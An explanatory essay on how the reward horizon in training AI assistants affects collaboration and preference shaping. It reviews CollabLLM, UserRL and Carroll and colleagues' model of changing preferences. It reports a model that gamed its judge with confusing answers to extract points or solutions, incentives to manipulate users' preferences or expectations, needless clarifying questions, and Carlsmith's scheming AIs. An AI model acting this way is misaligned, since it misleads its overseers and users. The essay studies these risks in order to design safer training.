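# Where to end the reinforcement learning horizon of an AI assistant: at the reply, the task or the session

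## What is a training horizon, and where can it end?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model, a program that produces text piece by piece, which its developers have trained further to make it useful in conversation. Much of that further training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces some behaviour, a person or a program scores the result, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This score, or reward, reflects only some of the behaviour's consequences. The training horizon is the span of future effects that count towards the reward for an action. A question from the assistant may annoy the user now but save her an afternoon of work. Where the horizon ends partly determines whether the assistant learns to ask such questions or to give replies that look good now but waste her time later.

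### Policies, rewards and episodes

Reinforcement learning treats behaviour as a sequence of steps. At step $t$ the learner is in a state $s_t$ (for an assistant, the conversation so far), takes an action $a_t$ (a reply), receives a number called the reward, and arrives in a new state. The rule that gives each action its probability in each state is the policy. An episode is the unit of experience over which the learner adds up reward, and the sum is the return. The standard aim of training, from which Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, also start, is to find the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return over $H$ steps. With $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$, the quantity to maximise is:

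$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_{H-1} \mid \pi \,\right]$$

The sum excludes rewards from step $H$ onwards, so training does not reward a policy for bringing them about. Many set-ups also multiply a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less.

How far $H$ steps reach depends on what a step is. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An engineer can treat each token as a step, or each turn, which is one user message and the assistant's reply to it. *Turn-PPO* (2025), which develops a training method for conversations of many turns, examines both choices. A 300-token reply is 300 steps if each token is a step and one step if each turn is, but training counts the same effects either way. Turns are the more informative unit for an assistant because the user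 can react only between them.

### Why ratings of single replies give a horizon of one turn

The standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has a horizon of one turn. People compare two replies to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use these judgements to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which replies people will prefer. The assistant then replies to a prompt from a stored collection, the reward model scores the reply, and the training procedure adjusts the policy. The next prompt comes from the same collection and does not depend on the reply, so one prompt and one completion make up a complete episode (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

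*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this as a decision problem with $T = 1$. The long sum reduces to $\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[r(a)]$, the expected score of one reply, and the episode ends as soon as the model has produced that reply. This kind of training is called myopic because only the immediate reward for each action counts.

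Long transcripts in the training data do not change this. *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) describes a common shortcut, which is to give the model the whole dialogue so far as context but train only on the last turn. However long the context, this training ignores the reply's effect on later turns. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes static from interactive settings. In a static setting, the conversation is fixed in advance, so the model's reply has no effect on what the user writes next. In an interactive setting, the user's next message depends on the reply. A clarifying question, for example, may bring out a constraint that the user had forgotten to mention. Later turns can therefore be used to judge an earlier reply only in an interactive setting.

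A rater can look ahead, however, and may score a clarifying question higher because she expects it to help. Her guess about the future then becomes part of the reward, though nobody checks it against what happens. Raters probably don't look ahead enough. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that "which response is better?" labels overweight smoothness and reassurance in the moment, and that developers rarely measure longer-term outcomes.

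### One request, four boundaries

The point where the training horizon ends is its boundary. The four common candidates are the reply, the task, the session, and the whole relationship between a user and an assistant. Following one request through all four shows what each one counts.

Suppose the director of a small charity opens a chat on Monday and asks for help with the annual report her trustees expect on Friday. The assistant can draft something straight away, or it can first ask what the trustees need to decide. She works on an outline for an hour and closes the chat. On Wednesday she comes back with the accounts, and on Friday she finishes the report and sends it. A month later she returns for help with a grant application. The work from the first request to the finished report is one task. Each continuous stretch of interaction, such as Monday's hour, is a session.

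With the boundary at the reply, only the first answer counts, judged on its own. An immediate draft looks like help and a question looks like delay, so the draft will often score higher. Some invented ratings out of ten show how quickly that can turn round:

| First move | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft at once, then correct it | 7 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 23 |
| Ask first, then draft | 5 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 30 |

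At a horizon of one turn the draft wins by 7 to 5. At two turns the question is already ahead, by 13 to 11. The assistant's options are the same in both cases, and so are the user's reactions; the only difference is how many of those reactions the training procedure adds up. (A plain sum of positive ratings has a fault of its own, since every extra turn adds to it and a long-winded conversation can beat a short one. A single score at the end avoids that.)

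A boundary at the end of the session includes everything up to when she closes Monday's chat, such as how often she had to correct the assistant and whether they agreed on an outline. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) uses roughly this approach, training on judgements that compare entire conversations because the long-term effect of a single reply may not be apparent when it appears. But the session's reward doesn't reflect later events, so if the outline pleases her on Monday and proves unworkable on Wednesday once the accounts arrive, Monday's reward doesn't change.

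A horizon that ends at the task also includes Wednesday and Friday, and therefore the finished report. Agents, which are language models that act through tools or in software environments, are already usually trained this way. *SAPO* (2026), a recent training method for agents, models each attempt at a task as an episode of finite length and gives an outcome reward when the episode is complete. Zhang and colleagues describe the general pattern as a reward on completion, possibly smaller rewards for progress, and zero otherwise. Completion is easy to score when a program can run unit tests on a piece of code, but an annual report has no such test, so a person or another model has to judge it.

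In this story the task outlasts the session. If she had finished the report in one sitting and then planned a holiday in the same chat, the session would have ended after the task. The end of the task and the end of the session are therefore different points, and their order varies from user to user.

The widest boundary includes the grant application a month later and any changes in the director by then. She may have become a better writer, but she may also have stopped checking the assistant's figures or come to like the kind of report it produces easily. All of these changes affect how future sessions go, so they can all affect the reward.

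*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues for moving in this direction because people now have sustained relationships with assistants that act as tutors, companions and colleagues, with effects well beyond one interaction. The paper's aim is long-term well-being, but the measure companies have available is retention, whether users come back, which is a poor substitute. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) tried predicted long-run retention as a direct target, mostly on simulated dialogues. This signal barely distinguished between candidate replies. The median advantage from selecting by it was 0.010, against 0.140 for a mixture of several behavioural signals. Rewarding only agreement with the user recovered 95% of the mixture's improvement in predicted retention. Simulated users may be easier to please than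 real ones, but the result suggests that a retention score could reinforce agreeing with the user.

The retention experiment also shows that where the horizon ends has little to do with when the assistant receives its reward. The horizon depends on which effects change the score, so an immediate reward can still have a long horizon. For example, a model that predicts whether a user will return next month can score a reply as soon as it is written. A multiturn-aware reward does the same over a shorter span by simulating how the conversation might continue.

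### Episode length and planning depth

In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues distinguish two meanings of the number $H$. It can be the length of an episode, in which case the learner counts down to a fixed end and acts as if nothing follows it. It can also be a planning depth. With this meaning, the learner finds the best plan for the next $H$ steps, carries out only the first action, and plans again from wherever it has arrived, so it always looks $H$ steps ahead.

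Their example has a start state and two actions, "stay" and "go". Staying returns the learner to the start state and gives a reward every time. Going gives a larger reward, but only once, and leads to a state that yields nothing in the long run. Let the reward be 1 for staying and 2 for going (any figure above 1 would do), and let $H$ be 3.

With episodes of three steps, the best policy stays twice and goes on the last step, for a return of 4. Staying throughout would bring 3, and going at once would bring 2. With a planning depth of three, the best plan from the start state is also to stay twice and then go. But the learner carries out only the first "stay", which leaves it in the start state, where it makes the same three-step plan again, so it never goes. With a planning depth of one, it goes immediately, because it compares only the reward of 1 for staying with the reward of 2 for going.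 It doesn't go at any greater depth.

At $H = 1$ the two readings agree, so the distinction hardly matters for standard RLHF. Carroll and colleagues describe using such a model over a whole conversation as replanning at a depth of one, where each reply is the best single reply. The distinction matters much more for longer horizons. If the charity director's episode ends with the finished report, the assistant's final reply on Friday is in the position of the last step in the example. A closing summary that oversells the report can earn a high rating, and the trustees' awkward questions come too late to count. With a moving window of ten turns, the reward for that same reply would include the next nine turns, which belong to the grant application a month later. Ending the horizon with the task or the session therefore means training on episodes that stop there, because a moving window about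 as long as a typical task would still run past the end.

### What a boundary does not limit

The training horizon determines which future effects earn reward. It does not determine how long the assistant can run or what it can remember once people use it. A model trained with rewards for single replies can still hold a conversation of a hundred turns. Many assistants also have a memory, which stores information about a user in one session for use in a later one. Because memory holds information from the past, it can cover several months even if the training horizon is one turn.

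Developers can also be wrong about where the boundary lies. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a study of whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, distinguishes two senses of "episode". The intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit that developers choose to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a chat with a user. The incentivized episode is the span over which training actively penalises a model for failing to optimise. If a training run lasts from January to July, the incentivized episode can be at most six months long, since no later consequence can have influenced the model, and it may be much shorter. The two often coincide, but calling a chat an episode doesn't ensure that they do. Whether consequences from later chats affect the training signal depends on how the developers have built the whole training procedure.

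Even a boundary that holds perfectly only lets a model ignore what happens after it without losing reward. It doesn't prevent the model from caring about what happens then. Carlsmith imagines a model that earns reward for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes. The model could end up with the goal of collecting as many coins as possible over all time, because that goal may earn it just as much reward in those ten minutes.

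### The proposal

The proposal is to end the horizon with the task or the session, which is late enough to reward collaboration and early enough not to reward preference shaping. Preference shaping means changing what a user wants or approves of, relative to what they would have wanted or approved of without the assistant. Carroll and colleagues build their formal model of changing preferences around the same comparison. Most of the benefit of a clarifying question or a sensible plan comes before the report is finished. Getting the director to prefer the kind of report that the assistant writes easily takes longer, and most of the benefit comes in the reports she asks for afterwards. If the horizon ends after the first report but before the later ones, training can reinforce collaboration while giving little reinforcement to preference shaping.

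Whether such a gap exists depends on how much of the benefit of good collaboration arrives before the task or session ends, and on how much of the gain from changing a user's preferences arrives only afterward.

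## What does an assistant learn when reward covers a whole task?

Several groups have trained assistants on rewards that depend on later turns of a conversation as well as the reply itself. Their experiments are the best evidence on how soon good collaboration helps. Most of these assistants completed more tasks than ordinarily trained ones, and the gains appeared within a few turns. Some also learned to ask questions when the request was already clear.

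### Why a question scores badly on its own

As with the charity director's report, a clarifying question can earn less reward than an immediate draft when reward covers only the current reply. *COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. A user wants a function that splits a text file into words using NLTK, a Python library for processing language. One reply immediately supplies code that also converts everything to lower case and deletes common words, which the user never requested. The other reply asks how the user wants the text split.

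Wu and colleagues scored both replies in several ways. A language model judging helpfulness rated the immediate code higher, as it looked more complete. Both replies scored zero on a test of the code, since the immediate code was wrong and the question contained no solution. The question scored far higher only when the score included simulated later turns, in which the user's answers led to code that passed every test.

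The code test scored both replies correctly. It measured what each had achieved so far, and by that measure a good question scores the same as a failed attempt. To teach an assistant to ask, the score therefore has to include a later turn, or at least someone's forecast of one. More accurate scoring of what a reply has already delivered can't teach this.

### How CollabLLM scores a reply by its future

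CollabLLM, the method that Wu and colleagues developed, simulates how the conversation might continue after each reply. Let $h$ be the conversation up to the user's latest message, $m$ the assistant's reply, $g$ the user's goal and $f$ a possible continuation. The multiturn-aware reward is the expected score of the whole conversation over those continuations:

$$\mathrm{MR}(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\left[\, R^*(h, m, f \mid g) \,\right]$$

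The conversation score $R^*$ combines task success, efficiency and engagement:

$$R^* \approx S - \min(\lambda N,\, 1) + E$$

$S$ measures the final product against a reference, for example by running tests on code. $N$ is the number of tokens in the conversation, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per token. For code and mathematics, $\lambda$ is 0.0005, so a conversation of 400 tokens loses 0.2, and the penalty stops growing at 2,000 tokens. $E$ is a score between 0 and 1 that a language model gives for qualities such as interactivity.

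Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to simulate the user in the continuations. Their prompt gave it the goal and instructions to be vague at first, make occasional mistakes and end the chat once satisfied. In the document task, the goal is a published article, and the simulator has to steer the assistant towards it without copying it out.

Simulating every conversation to its end would take a lot of compute, so a window $w$ caps the number of future turns. The main experiments used $w = 2$ and three simulated continuations for each reply. The window moves with the conversation, so it is a planning depth, not an episode length. It can't extend into another task here, because each simulated user has one goal and leaves after reaching it. The horizon therefore ends two turns after the reply or when the task ends, whichever comes first.

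To produce training data, GPT-4o played the assistant and generated several replies at each turn. The procedure computed the multiturn-aware reward of each reply, marked a high-scoring one as "chosen" and a lower-scoring one as "rejected", and continued the conversation from the chosen reply. This produced 500 conversations of about five turns for each of three tasks.

Wu and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters. They trained one version to imitate the chosen replies and another with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes chosen replies more likely relative to rejected ones. They then trained both versions further on their own replies. The DPO model continued with DPO, while the imitating model switched to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that uses the score directly as the reward.

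### Results with simulated users

The three test tasks were writing a document, solving a programming problem and solving a hard mathematics problem, each in conversation with a simulated user. The comparison included plain Llama and the same model with a prompt telling it to ask questions and take the initiative. The CollabLLM figures below are for the version with the second stage of DPO.

| Measure | Plain Llama | Llama prompted to ask | CollabLLM |
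|---|---|---|---|
| Document: overlap with goal article (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code: tests passed (%) | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Mathematics: correct answers (%) | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |
| Interactivity, document | 46.0 | 62.0 | 92.0 |
| Interactivity, code | 22.0 | 33.7 | 52.0 |
| Interactivity, mathematics | 44.0 | 46.0 | 60.0 |

Wu and colleagues summarise these results as average gains of 18.5% in task performance and 46.3% in interactivity over the best baseline. The task figure averages relative gains from low starting points. In mathematics, 16.5% against 12.5% is a relative gain of 32%, but only eight more correct answers on 200 problems. The interactivity figure is slightly too high because its mathematics component compares CollabLLM with plain Llama instead of the stronger prompted version. Correcting that lowers the average to about 44%.

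CollabLLM did better with conversations that averaged 13.3% fewer tokens than the best baseline's. Length matters because an assistant could raise its success rate by dragging out each conversation until the simulated user had revealed everything.

### How far ahead the reward has to look

The most useful experiment for choosing a horizon varied the window and kept the task the same. Wu and colleagues trained versions of the document assistant on three rewards for the immediate reply and three multiturn-aware rewards. The immediate rewards were a judge's helpfulness score, the task metric alone, and the task metric together with efficiency and engagement, which is the CollabLLM formula at $w = 0$. The multiturn-aware rewards used $w = 1$, 2 and 3.

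All three multiturn-aware rewards produced better documents, shorter conversations and higher interactivity than the immediate rewards. Wider windows generally helped more, and Wu and colleagues chose $w = 2$ as a compromise between these gains and the amount of simulation required. The $w = 0$ version had the same three terms in its reward and still did worse, so taking account of what the user did next improved results beyond what those terms achieved alone.

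*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) had earlier found a similar effect from adding one turn. It compared ordinary preference labels, which covered one turn, with labels that covered two. Models trained on the two-turn labels answered questions better and learned to judge when a clarifying question was worth asking.

These results are the most direct evidence that much of the benefit of collaboration arrives within a few turns, well before a task typically ends, but they don't show that all of it does. The window experiment covered only document writing and stopped at three turns. Its training conversations averaged 4.6 turns, so a three-turn window often reached the end of the conversation. If the charity director's outline proves unworkable on Wednesday, that failure may come dozens of turns after the point where a question would have prevented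 it. The simulated users also had no later session in which further benefits could appear.

The simulated users' goals were also fixed. The simulator has the target article from the start, and nothing the assistant writes can change that target. The experiment therefore measures the benefits of looking ahead in a setting where the assistant cannot shape users' preferences.

### What people made of it

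Wu and colleagues also recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each participant wrote a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with one of three anonymous assistants: plain Llama, the prompted version or CollabLLM. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6%, and its users spent 10.4% less time than those using plain Llama. About 57% of CollabLLM users gave their document one of the top marks, compared with 39% of plain Llama users.

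Ratings given during the conversation fell for plain Llama between the sixth and ninth turns and rose for CollabLLM, although CollabLLM was trained with a lookahead of only two turns. One participant complained that plain Llama had agreed with nearly everything and that "there was no discussion".

However, the study's design favoured an assistant that asks questions. Participants had to complete at least eight exchanges and were told not to paste in all their preparatory notes at once. Each person therefore had information that the assistant lacked, and nobody could save time by leaving with a usable draft after two messages. The study is good evidence that questions help people who have a rough idea and half an hour to develop it, but weaker evidence that they help people who already know what they want.

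### How credit reaches the earlier turns

A reward that covers a whole task makes it hard to tell which replies to reinforce, a problem known as credit assignment that a one-turn reward doesn't have. If a ten-turn tutoring conversation ends with the right answer, some of the tutor's replies helped and others may have wasted time. CollabLLM avoids this problem by simulating separate continuations of the conversation for every candidate reply, which takes a lot of computation. Researchers have since tried methods that need less.

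Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, score each conversation once, at the end, and then divide the score among its turns. A second language model learns to predict the final outcome from the whole conversation. It does so by adding up a small contribution from every token, so the contributions within turn $k$ can be summed to give that turn a value $v_k$. In the more successful version of the method, the turn then receives this share of the outcome $R$:

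$$r_k = \frac{e^{v_k/\eta}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/\eta}}\; R$$

The constant $\eta$ controls how unequal the shares are. Suppose $\eta$ is 1 and three turns have values of 2, 1 and 0. The turns receive about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 if the conversation succeeds ($R = 1$), and 0 each if it fails ($R = 0$). In one tutoring example, the first reply, which dealt with an ambiguity in the student's question, soon earned the largest share.

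Wang and colleagues compared dividing credit among turns with giving every turn the same final score, using a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, and one training algorithm. Dividing credit raised accuracy in mathematics tutoring from 29.1% to 32.5%. In medical diagnosis, the model was correct 25.5% of the time before this training, 65.1% when every turn got the same score, and 69.2% when credit was divided. Most of the improvement in diagnosis therefore came from rewarding the outcome, and dividing credit added about four points.

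The shares also agreed fairly well with human judgement. Three experts picked the best and worst turns in 32 conversations, and the learned values matched 48 of their 64 choices, compared with about 16 expected by chance.

UserRL, a collection of eight training environments with simulated users, shows what happens when early turns get no credit. In one environment the assistant has to guess what the user is thinking of, and its questions earn nothing by themselves even though they narrow down the answer. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, found that training quickly collapsed if each turn received only its own immediate reward. The best results came from treating all turns in an attempt equally and scoring the attempt as a whole with a discount on later gains:

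$$R(\tau) = \sum_{j=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-1} r_j$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, for instance, a success in turn 3 counts for 0.81 and the same success in turn 8 for 0.48. Under this rule a question is worth asking if it brings the answer forward, but not if it merely delays it. The eight-billion-parameter model averaged 0.565 across the environments with this discounted score and 0.508 with a plain sum. (One environment rewards the assistant for changing the simulated user's opinion, so influence can pay within a task too.)

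Qian and colleagues found that more elaborate formulas for crediting individual turns did not help. This need not conflict with the results on dividing up the final score, because Wang and colleagues also found that dividing it at random was no better overall than sharing it equally. Crediting turns differently is useful when the training procedure has learned which turns mattered, and a fixed formula does not include that information.

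UserRL also gives a rough idea of how long the useful part of a conversation lasts. The assistant had up to 16 turns, but in the best case its last gain came after an average of 6.6 turns. Qian and colleagues interpret this as unused potential. It also means that a 16-turn horizon extended well past most of the gains for these tasks and models.

*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) ends the reward horizon much earlier, at each clarifying question. A language model judged each question for relevance, clarity and whether it would help to complete the task. A further reward encouraged the correct output format, but there was no reward for completing the task. On simulated tasks such as booking hotels and restaurants, the success rate still rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, and the average conversation shortened from 8.1 turns to 5.8.

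This result seriously challenges the idea that assistants need a longer horizon to collaborate. If a judge can recognise a good question in advance, training can reward it immediately instead of tracing credit back from the outcome. But the choice of training dialogues also supplied information about the future. Acikgoz and colleagues built the dialogues around deliberately ambiguous requests and kept only those in which clarification led to success, so they had already established that asking was the right move. They also trained and tested on dialogues from the same source, so it is unclear how well the skill would carry over to requests where asking may be pointless.

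### Unnecessary questions

Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that their reward doesn't penalize excessive questions and might encourage repetitive ones. CollabLLM's reward does penalize length, but the trained model still asked too often. Wu and colleagues tested the programming-trained version on Abg-CoQA, a set of questions, some of them ambiguous, about short stories. For example, after a story in which a child visits a zoo with her grandparents, "Where did they go when they left?" could refer to leaving the zoo or to the grandparents leaving the child.

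The model asked for clarification on 52.84% of ambiguous questions, up from 16.26%. But it also asked more needless questions, answering only 72.32% of clear questions directly, down from 90.40%.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often users' requests are ambiguous. If an unnecessary question and a missed one do equal harm, the trained model makes fewer mistakes only when more than about a third of requests are ambiguous. Wu and colleagues report that average accuracy rose from 53.3% to 62.6%, but this average gives ambiguous and clear questions equal weight, so an assistant that mostly receives clear requests could become worse overall. In practice, a needless question often does less harm than an answer to the wrong question, which would lower the one-third threshold.

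The reward may explain why the model asks so many questions. With the token penalty used for code, a question and answer totalling 60 tokens reduced the reward by 0.03. In testing, the judge rated interactivity on a three-grade scale, with the top grade for an assistant that "asks all relevant questions". If training used the same scale, moving up one grade would add 0.5 to the reward, far more than the penalty for the exchange.

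*Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) uses an explicit penalty for asking a clarifying question. If a question raises the expected accuracy of the answer by $\delta$ and carries a penalty of $\alpha$, asking earns more reward than answering directly when $\alpha < \delta$. Suppose a question would raise the chance of a correct answer from 70% to 85%. The assistant should ask it if the penalty is 0.10, but answer directly if the penalty is 0.20. Developers could set a high penalty for a user in a hurry and a low one where mistakes have serious consequences.

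It is hard to set a good penalty for involving the user during training. In *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization*, Yao, Cen and colleagues (2026) first tried subtracting a fixed amount from the reward for every action that involved the user. Larger penalties reduced the demands on the user but also hurt task performance, because the assistant explored less. They then penalised the assistant only when it returned to the user without having obtained new information since the last time. Before this reinforcement learning, they also trained the model on examples of planning and revising hypotheses.

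In an environment where the task is to discover a hidden mathematical rule, the resulting four-billion-parameter model scored 0.69, against 0.53 for a model trained with UserRL. The share of its actions that involved the user fell from 38% to 21%. This share counted only answers submitted for the user to check, not requests for clues. The experiment therefore shows that training can reduce one kind of burden on the user without hurting task performance, but it doesn't measure unnecessary clarifying questions.

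A task-length horizon is compatible with such prices, since the user's effort and the benefit of the question both fall within it.

### Simulated users and model judges

Almost all of these gains come from training with simulated users, who differ from real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 human participants on 165 tasks. The simulated users gave uniformly more positive feedback than the people, and more capable models were not reliably more realistic users. Training may therefore fail to penalize replies that would irritate a real user, especially repeated questions.

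An assistant can also perform worse with simulated users than with real ones. When Qian and colleagues replaced the simulated user with real people in the guessing game, the larger model's success rate rose from 56% to 78%. The simulator had mostly given one-word answers, whereas people treated the task as a cooperative game and volunteered hints. The test was small and the task playful, but the result suggests that simulators can understate the value of asking questions as well as the annoyance it causes.

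Model judges add a further risk, because training reinforces whatever the judge rewards, even when the judge is wrong. Yao and colleagues observed this in a riddle environment, where a model trained with UserRL learned to write long answers that confused the judge into awarding points or revealing the solution. With a different model as judge, it earned only about 15% of its training reward, while a model trained with their own method kept 57.5%. The exploit worked entirely within the task, so setting the horizon at the end of the task could not have prevented it.

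The engagement term in CollabLLM's reward makes its interactivity results hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues trained the model to raise a judge's rating of how engaging it was, and the improvement they reported was also in a judge's rating of engagement. The task scores are more independent, and they don't always rise with interactivity. The PPO version wrote documents closer to the goal than the DPO version in the table above (38.5 against 36.8) and passed more code tests (14.0% against 13.0%), but its interactivity was lower on both tasks.

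Wang and colleagues rewarded the task outcome, with a penalty for length and no term for engagement, and this still improved tutoring, writing and diagnosis. An engagement term therefore seems unnecessary for learning to collaborate within a task. Leaving it out would also remove a direct reward for pleasing the user in ways that don't improve the work.

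## When does changing a user's preferences become worth it to the assistant?

The simulated users in those experiments had fixed goals, so the assistants could not gain reward by changing what a user wanted. Real users' goals change, and sometimes the assistant is the cause. Carroll and colleagues modeled users whom the assistant can change in this way, and worked out how the reward for changing them depends on the horizon. Their results make it possible to state the conditions under which ending the horizon early works, but they do not support a simple rule that shorter horizons are safer.

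### One reward function for each state of mind

The usual reinforcement learning model of states $S$, actions $A$ and rewards is called a Markov decision process, or MDP. Its transition function $T$ gives the probability of each next state, and its single reward function $R$ never changes. A Dynamic Reward MDP adds a set $\Theta$ of cognitive states, each with its own reward function:

$$M = \langle S,\ \Theta,\ A,\ T,\ \{R_\theta\}_{\theta \in \Theta} \rangle$$

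The cognitive state $\theta$ covers anything about the person that affects how she evaluates a step, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition function determines both the next cognitive state and the next external state $s$, so one action can change both. For the charity director, $s$ might be the conversation and the current draft, and $\theta$ would include her taste in reports. The same page of charts could score 4 under her current taste and 8 under her taste in a year.

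A person's reward function covers more than her preferences. In Carroll and colleagues' informal definition, it is whatever the best available method for learning rewards would infer about her at that moment. Present methods cannot cleanly separate a new taste from a new belief or a bad mood. If the assistant tells the director that her trustees find charts confusing, her scores change, although most people would say it had informed her rather than changed her preferences. The theory therefore covers every change in how a user scores the assistant, including preference shaping.

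The model also leaves open whose judgement should count when the person changes halfway through. A developer who collects clicks or ratings as they occur is using the judgement the person has at each step. The total is then the real-time reward:

$$U_{\mathrm{RT}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

An action that changes $\theta$ early affects every later term of this sum, so influencing the user can increase the total reward. Recommender systems that learn from engagement come close to this objective, as would an assistant that learned from its own users' ratings over many sessions. One alternative is to score everything by the user's initial preferences, but that has its own problems. Everything below uses real-time reward.

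One could instead put $\theta$ into the state and return to an ordinary MDP with one reward function. The most straightforward way of doing this gives real-time reward again, which leaves out any view the director has today about the reports she would happily accept next year. She may dislike the idea of becoming someone who accepts them, and separate reward functions keep that view in the model.

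### Influence compared with doing nothing

Saying that an assistant changed someone requires a comparison. Carroll and colleagues compare each policy $\pi$ with an inaction policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, which does nothing at every step. The person's cognitive state may still change under inaction, because she talks to colleagues and gets older. The probabilities of her possible paths through $\Theta$ under inaction are her natural reward evolution. A policy influences her if it makes those probabilities different:

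$$P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) \neq P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that maximises it changes the person's development from what it would have been. If even one of these policies leaves her development unchanged, a learner can collect the maximum reward without influencing her, so by this definition the objective creates no incentive.

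The definition includes side effects. Suppose a developer rewards an assistant only for behaving as randomly as possible. If the random behaviour changes the user, as it may, the objective creates an influence incentive even though the reward does not depend on her state. Under earlier definitions, which were based on a causal route from the reward through the user's preferences, this change would have counted as an accident. The broader definition suits the question of horizons because a user whose preferences have shifted is no better off if the shift was a by-product.

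This criterion for influence ignores the size of a change, however, so a slight change in the probabilities counts just as a conversion does. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) uses a graded measure, the distance between the expected preferences under a policy and under a reference policy. It limits the sum of this distance over a horizon to restrict total change, and sets a limit per step to prevent rapid change. The paper focuses on large or fast shifts that the system drives, especially those that leave people worse off.

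Both approaches depend on a baseline that is hard to specify for an assistant. Declining to reply could serve as the inaction baseline, but the director would then write the report herself or use another assistant, and either could change her taste. Carroll and colleagues faced a similar choice in an example about news recommendations. They treated ordinary news as inaction and called the choice somewhat arbitrary.

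### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main worked example, a system chooses at each step whether to show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his ordinary views. With his ordinary views, Bob rates doing nothing 10 and the conspiracy theories −100. As a conspiracy theorist, he rates doing nothing −100 and the theories 100.

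Over $H$ steps, a system that always shows the content receives −100 once and 100 on each of the remaining $H-1$ steps, for a total of $100H - 200$. A system that always does nothing receives $10H$.

| Horizon (steps) | Always do nothing | Always show the content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 |

Influencing Bob earns 110 points less than inaction on the first step and 90 points more on each later step, so converting him becomes worthwhile at a horizon of three steps. In an episode with a fixed end, if Bob still has his ordinary views with two steps left, inaction earns more. With a moving window of three steps, the assistant always looks far enough ahead for converting him to be worthwhile.

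A short horizon protects Bob less if his preferences have already changed when he arrives. Showing him the content earns 100 immediately and stopping earns −100, so even a one-step horizon rewards continuing to show it.

The rewards and transitions alone do not determine whether the influence is bad. Carroll and colleagues use the same ones in a second example, where an AI trainer decides whether to nudge Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch, to work out. Diana objects to the nudge when she is tired but is glad of it when she is energised. Many people who would protect Bob would want Diana nudged, even though the two cases are mathematically identical. Cutting the horizon to two steps removes the incentive to influence Bob and the incentive to nudge Diana.

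If ordinary Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, a penalty of −100 is arguably too small, and it should grow with the time he would spend as one. With a large enough penalty, conversion would not be worth it to the assistant at any horizon. But ordinary Bob could then set his score strategically to block the change, converted Bob could raise his own scores to secure it, and the two could keep responding to each other indefinitely. More fundamentally, real-time reward adds up scores from different versions of a person as though they shared a scale.

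Another example in the same paper shows this more clearly. In her original state, a person gives inaction 5 and influence 0. After influence, she gives inaction 25 and influence 20. She therefore prefers inaction by 5 points in both states. Yet over two steps, inaction earns $5 + 5 = 10$, while influencing her first and then doing nothing earns $0 + 25 = 25$. Influence earns more because she scores both options higher afterwards. An assistant could gain in the same way by lowering the director's expectations of a good report, without giving her any new preference.

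### Why the advice on horizons conflicted

Earlier researchers disagreed about how long the horizon should be. Krueger and colleagues in 2020, and Micah Carroll with three co-authors in 2023, argued for myopic systems as a way to avoid influence incentives. Everitt and colleagues in 2021 and Farquhar and colleagues in 2022 gave examples in which a one-step horizon produces such incentives. In a 2019 talk about YouTube's recommender system, Chen suggested that a longer horizon can remove some of them. A later paper by Carroll and colleagues reconciles these positions by separating three effects of the horizon.

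A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If changing someone's mind takes $N$ steps, a learner with a horizon shorter than $N$ cannot carry out the whole plan during training. A learner with a longer horizon can still carry out every shorter plan, so extending the horizon adds possibilities without removing any. These include good influence, such as teaching a difficult concept.

Changing a user's preferences usually means giving up some reward that the assistant could have earned by simply helping, as with the 110 points in Bob's case. Extra steps also give the assistant time to make up that loss, which supports the argument for myopia.

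A longer horizon can also discourage influence that earns reward quickly but loses it later, as clickbait does when readers stop trusting the source. A learner whose horizon ends before the loss has no reason to avoid it. Chen's advice relies on this effect, which also explains why Everitt and Farquhar's one-step examples are compatible with that advice.

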